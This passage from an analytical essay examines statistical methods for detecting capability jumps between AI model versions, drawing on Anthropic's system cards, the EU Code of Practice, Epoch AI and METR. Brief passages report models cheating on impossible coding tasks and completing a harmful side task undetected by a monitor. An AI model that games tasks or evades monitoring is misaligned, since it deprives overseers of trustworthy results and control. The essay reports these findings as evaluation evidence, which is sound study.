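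The value of $k$ is the weakest part of the argument. If each point on the automated test corresponded to two points in the trial, the bound for the first new version would rise from 48 to 51. Estimating $k$ requires several models that have gone through both kinds of test, but developers run the expensive trials on few models. A new version may also gain an ability that the automated test does not measure, in which case no value of $k$ is right.

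Any mistake in the old finding also carries over into the comparison. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to. While preparing the addendum, it found that the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%, so it would have seemed more than three times as likely to cheat if compared with the original figure.

### Missed jumps and needless assessments

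How much these errors matter depends on what the developer does when the evidence is unclear. The developer could order an assessment only after finding a significant gain, or order one unless the new version passes the non-superiority test.

Consider 100 updates, of which ten have truly gained 5 points and 90 have gained nothing. The developer uses 500 questions, a 5-point margin and the standard errors from the earlier example. The expected numbers of mistakes are:

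| When the developer orders an assessment | Comparison | Missed jumps (of 10) | Needless assessments (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a significant gain | Paired | 2.1 | 2 |
| Only after a significant gain | Unpaired | 6.4 | 2 |
| Unless the upper bound is below the margin | Paired | 0.5 | 12 |
| Unless the upper bound is below the margin | Unpaired | 0.5 | 46 |

With paired data, requiring the version to pass the margin test catches about 1.6 more jumps and adds about nine needless assessments, or roughly six for each extra jump. Requiring the test is the better policy if missing a jump is worse than running six needless assessments. That seems likely for a model close to a dangerous threshold, but doubtful for one far below it. The ratio would change with the share of updates that are jumps, which a developer can only estimate.

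The margin rule also gives the developer a reason to test well, because a poor test creates more work for it. In the table, ignoring the pairing under this rule nearly quadruples the number of needless assessments and leaves the number of missed jumps unchanged. If the developer instead assesses only after a significant gain, ignoring the pairing triples the number of missed jumps without adding any assessments.

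### Comparisons with a stronger model

Anthropic's 2026 system cards often compare a new model with a more capable one that the company has already assessed. If the stronger model did not reach a threshold, a model that is no more capable should not reach it either. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.8's ability to do AI research between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 5 its most capable Sonnet model but said it did not advance the frontier set by the larger Opus and Mythos models.

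The argument was harder to make for Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic judged it no more capable than Claude Fable 5 overall, or than Claude Mythos 5 in biology. Anthropic therefore ran only automated biology tests, without expert red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people. But Opus 5 often matched or beat Mythos 5 on those tests, such as by scoring 0.59 against 0.56 on virology questions with images.

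Anthropic ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 partly because of a test in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. In one, the model abandoned part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced none and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributed both results to the model getting stuck checking its own work.

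This is useful evidence of how Opus 5 fails, but weak evidence about which model is better. Only one of the three runs succeeded, and by chance alone that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run the experiment at scale. A larger test, in which both models had eight attempts at improving on earlier RNA designs, gave some support for Mythos 5 being better, as Opus 5 did slightly worse on all but one measure.

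Anthropic also called the two models "statistically indistinguishable" on its capability index, where Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). If the errors are independent, the upper bound on Opus 5's lead is about 6 points, so the scores do not show that the models are equally capable.

The intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. If no benchmark was repeated within a subset, the standard deviation of a simple average across subsets would be only half its true standard error. On the other hand, the two models share many benchmarks, so their errors are probably correlated. Anthropic could measure this with the refits it already has, by subtracting one model's index from the other's in each refit and reporting the spread of the differences.

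The lower ranking of Opus 5 has better support in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits. That was fewer than the 132 from Mythos 5, the strongest model, but far more than the two from Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5. Anthropic gave Opus 5 cybersecurity safeguards close to those of Fable 5.

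The same reasoning now covers smaller models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, with an index score of 167.93 against 169.12. Since Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher thresholds for weapons or automated research, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 did not either. Partly because it placed Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the lighter protections used for Opus 5. It tested Claude Haiku 5.5's biological abilities with automated tests only, because the model was not at the frontier.

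A model that is weaker on most tests can still be stronger on some. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a task that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions in new designs. A developer that relies on a stronger model's results to assess a weaker one therefore needs to compare the two in each dangerous domain as well as on an overall index.

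The argument also doesn't work for a model's behaviour. A less capable model can be more willing to deceive its users, so Anthropic assessed this risk separately for both small models. In one test, when the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 completed a harmful side task undetected 6% of the time, against 49% for Opus 5.5. Part of the gap arose because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, and those refusals provide little evidence about whether it could have succeeded.

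### The European Union's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice contains a comparable test. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

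- The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

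The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the benchmarks to cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.

The code sets no numerical margin. A company could read "within a negligible margin of error" as permission to ignore any gain that is not statistically significant, which would favour weak tests. But the code also requires companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This fits the non-superiority test much better, because greater uncertainty makes that test harder to pass. Companies must also run the benchmarks under the code's general rules for model evaluations, and its glossary lists adequate sample sizes, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to show that results are valid.

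Requiring the new version's raw score to be no higher than the old one's on every benchmark would be extremely strict. Two equally able models with independent results on 16 benchmarks would meet that requirement by chance about once in 65,000 comparisons. It is more practical to require the upper bound on the gain to be below a margin on every benchmark. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a notable gain on any one benchmark still has at most a 5% chance of being missed, but it does need more questions. With a 5-point margin, two equal versions would pass a single 500-question test about 87% of the time, but would pass ten independent tests of that size only about 25% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 860 questions per test.

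A model that qualifies for a given risk still needs some assessment, but the company need not arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the regular six-monthly update of its safety report. Anthropic's old rule went further and required no more testing for a model below its standard.

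The reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4, for example, would meet the date condition. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another suitable one or complete the work it skipped.

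## Telling a jump from the expected rate of progress

Successive versions usually improve, so even a clearly significant gain may be nothing unusual. To call it a jump, a developer also needs a forecast of ordinary progress. If earlier versions improved by $r$ points a month and the new one came out $t$ months after the old one, the excess gain is the observed gain minus the expected one:

$$E = D - rt$$

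The forecast has its own error, $SE_F$, because the developer estimates $r$ from a handful of past versions and because versions scatter around any trend. If this error is independent of the error in the comparison,

$$SE_E = \sqrt{SE_D^2 + SE_F^2}$$

Suppose the new version in the running example came out four months after the old one, and earlier versions had gained half a point a month. The expected gain is 2 points, which leaves an excess of 2. If such forecasts typically miss by 1.5 points, the standard error of the excess is about 2.3 and $z$ is only 0.9. The new version is probably better than the old one, but there is little evidence of a jump. Adding more questions would not establish whether there was one, since $z$ would be only 1.3 even if the developer measured the gain perfectly.

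Dividing the excess by $r$ converts it to time. Here the new version is four months ahead of the trend, with a standard error of almost five months.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A trend needs several years of versions, and few benchmarks stay useful that long. Old ones reach their ceiling, and the earliest models would have failed almost everything on the new ones. Item response theory, a set of methods for estimating people's abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, offers a way to link them. Capability indices apply it to whole benchmarks. If version $m$ scores $p_{mb}$ on benchmark $b$, the usual model is

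$$\ln\frac{p_{mb}}{1-p_{mb}} = a_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

Here $C_m$ is the version's capability, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a version would score 50%. The slope $a_b$ describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A fitting routine finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores, even if many scores are missing. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Anthropic anchors its index by setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130.

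The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that such an index can combine many benchmarks but is harder to interpret than a measure with a real-world unit, such as hours of human work.

When two versions take the same benchmark, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison:

$$C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{a_b}\left(\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

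For the running example's scores of 60% and 64%, the expression in brackets is 0.17. If the versions were tested on different benchmarks, the two difficulties would no longer cancel. The developer would have to estimate the difference in difficulty from other models tested on both benchmarks, and any error in that estimate would carry over directly into the measured gain. With few such models, the scores of a whole group of versions can shift together. Anthropic warns that few models and tests link its internal results to Epoch AI's public ones, so scores on its version of the index, AECI, are not directly comparable with public scores.

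An index also loses the question-by-question pairing that makes small differences visible, because it uses only each benchmark's overall score. It combines uneven gains into a single number, so the result depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the developer included.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used AECI to check whether its progress had sped up. The fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It treated each configuration of a model, such as with or without written reasoning, as a separate model. To estimate the trend, Anthropic kept only the best configuration of each Claude model, and only models that scored higher than all earlier ones. This left few points, but Anthropic argued that the trend had been steady enough for a real departure from it to be visible.

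It then fitted two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. A single large step would produce just such a spread. If progress continues at $b$ points a year and the last model lands $J$ points above the line, then measuring from a model released $\Delta t$ years earlier gives a ratio of

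$$R = 1 + \frac{J}{b\,\Delta t}$$

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. With these numbers, the formula gives a ratio of 3.6 when measured from Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and 2.1 when measured from Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6. The same lead over the line would give a ratio of 1.4 if measured from a model released a year before Mythos Preview.

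The excess gain depends less on the release date than the ratio does. If Anthropic had released the same model one month later, the ratio measured from Opus 4.6 would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.4, and the excess from 5.8 points to 4.7. The date to use is debatable, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

The uncertainty in the 5.8-point excess can be estimated from Anthropic's error bars, which come from the 100 refits on random subsets of the benchmarks. The error bars are wide for Mythos Preview because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure it precisely. In a refit that Anthropic published in June, the 95% interval for the model's best snapshot ran from 156.2 to 162.8, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points and a $z$ of 3.4 for the excess. But intervals from 80% subsets can be only half as wide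 as they should be. Doubling the standard error lowers $z$ to 1.7, and allowing for error in the forecast would lower it further.

Anthropic also tested the slope ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found it relatively stable. In a separate walk-forward analysis, it refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. This is the right check because the size of past surprises determines $SE_F$, but Anthropic did not report the result.

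The greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. A different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview's lead larger or smaller. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracked, and acknowledged that this was also a selection.

### Double the rate of progress

The slope matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if two conditions hold:

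- It observes or expects progress in overall capability at twice the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has sustained, over at least three model generations, without significant AI help.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes still greater acceleration likely if the trend continues.

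Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute grows 9x a year, so the doubled rate is $9 \times 9 = 81$x a year, not 18x. On an index that rises in a straight line, 13.6 points a year would become 27.2. Doubling the researchers' output might not double the rate, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as compute for experiments.

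Anthropic also clarified in the July revision that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but other obstacles kept the overall rate constant. A developer that tracked only the overall rate of progress could then miss how much its research had come to depend on AI.

Mythos Preview's slope ratio was above 2 for some breakpoints and below 2 for others, so the choice of breakpoint alone could determine whether the model met the numerical part of the test. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion on what had caused the change in slope.

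### What caused the bend

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help in making those advances. This is Anthropic's most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic kept the advances secret and gave further detail only to external reviewers.

Anthropic also argued that the slope reflects past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, while the threshold concerns Mythos Preview's own effect on later research. That is a reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it does not show that earlier models had contributed little. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development and whether the model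 would do so now.

Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than 2x, and that reaching 2x would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a power of productivity, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress by only about 1.3x. With an exponent of 0.5, the same gain would double it. The conclusion that progress sped up by less than 2x therefore depends heavily on how progress scales with productivity, which nobody has measured well.

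Anthropic had also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or turned out to be competent work on a human's idea.

Mythos Preview's size may instead explain its score. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1 point above the old line, from which the blogger thezvi concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the larger model's extra size had put it above the trend. On that view, Anthropic's line changed direction because it switched from one class of model to another, and a developer should compare models of the same class. Opus 5 complicates the argument because in July it became the first Opus model to score above the trend, level with the larger Mythos 5. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not read it as a further change in slope.

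Later evidence on AI's contribution is mixed. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, METR concluded in a heavily redacted study that AI might be doubling Anthropic's pace, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### One large step or a faster pace

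A single model above the trend is equally consistent with a one-time step and a lasting acceleration, so telling them apart requires results from later models. After a step, later versions improve at the old rate from a higher level, while after an acceleration their lead over the old trend keeps growing.

An early test came in June, when Mythos 5 scored 161.3. That was 2.4 points more than the best snapshot of Mythos Preview had scored two months earlier, and the old rate predicted a gain of 2.3 points. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the line upward once and that the result was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

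The point estimates fit that reading almost perfectly, but the test was weak. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gain is about 2.7 points. The data contradict a slope 4.3 times the old one, which would have produced a gain of about 10 points. They don't rule out a doubled slope, which would have produced a gain of 4.7 points, less than one standard error from the observed gain.

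Comparing later scores with the old line is less conclusive. The excesses below are approximate because Anthropic refits the whole index each time, so the scores come from different fits.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Index score | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | about 6 |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | about 6 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | about 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 169.1 | about 10 |

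The models stayed close to a line parallel to the old one until July, as they would after a single step. The score then rose by 7.8 points in the three and a half months from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5, twice the old rate. Each score has an error of about 2 points, so the excess over the old rate is only about 1.4 standard errors. The excess could be chance, a second step or the start of a faster trend.

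To find how many versions would settle the question, suppose they arrive at equal intervals of $\Delta$ and each score has a typical error of $\sigma$. A line fitted to $n$ versions, starting with the one that jumped, has a slope with standard error

$$SE_{\text{slope}} = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

If the old rate of 13.6 points a year is known exactly, the true rate has doubled and a version arrives every two months, an 80% chance of detecting the change in a one-sided 5% test requires:

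| Typical error in each score (points) | Versions needed | Months from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |

Anthropic's published intervals imply errors of about 2 points, or about 4 if those intervals are half as wide as they should be. Telling a doubled rate from a single step would therefore take between six months and a year. Releasing more often would barely help, because with an error of 2 points and a version every month, the developer would need seven versions, which would still take six months.

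Anthropic's policy does not require waiting that long, because it covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. The policy uses three model generations to define the baseline, not how long the faster rate must last. A rule requiring a new assessment after any large excess gain would not require waiting either, because one such gain can make a model dangerous even if no others follow.

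### Seven months ahead in cybersecurity

A general index can hide a jump in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied the same approach to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

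These figures are for the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some testers had used an earlier checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and they could reasonably report that Mythos Preview was no great advance. Both sides of that dispute used the same name for models of clearly different ability. Scores on many of the first benchmarks were also close to the maximum, and the gap became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

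Not every weakness in ExploitGym allows an attacker to run code, so Epoch AI set the highest achievable score at 65% instead of 100% when building the index. It found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. The April version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch AI had to leave this result out because the UK AI Security Institute had not published the average progress that the index needed.

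There is evidence of a jump in exploiting vulnerabilities, but not in finding them. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models on this work, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities in a search that large. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI could not measure any gain beyond the expected rate in finding vulnerabilities, because every benchmark for that skill had reached its ceiling.

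### Time horizons

METR measures progress in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. For model $j$ and a task that takes a human time $t$, METR's standard method fits

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j\log_2 t$$

The horizon is the $t$ at which $p_j(t)$ is one half, and it equals $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. This model is item response theory with human time in place of difficulty.

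METR estimated in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that doubling rate, a model seven months ahead of trend would have a horizon almost four times as long as expected.

Single estimates have often been too uncertain to show even that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The horizon therefore grew by 1.3 doublings, compared with the 0.6 expected if horizons double every four months. The excess of 0.6 doublings is smaller than its standard error, which is at least 0.9. The interval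 was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the older task set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

The trend is much more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, some of which are estimates because no human finished the task. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the error cancels when one version's horizon is divided by another's. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled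 people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that moved quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range would have shown a jump on METR's plot without having improved unusually fast.

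The trend also mainly covers tasks that a computer can score. According to Newsroom America, METR's update included work that requires more judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.
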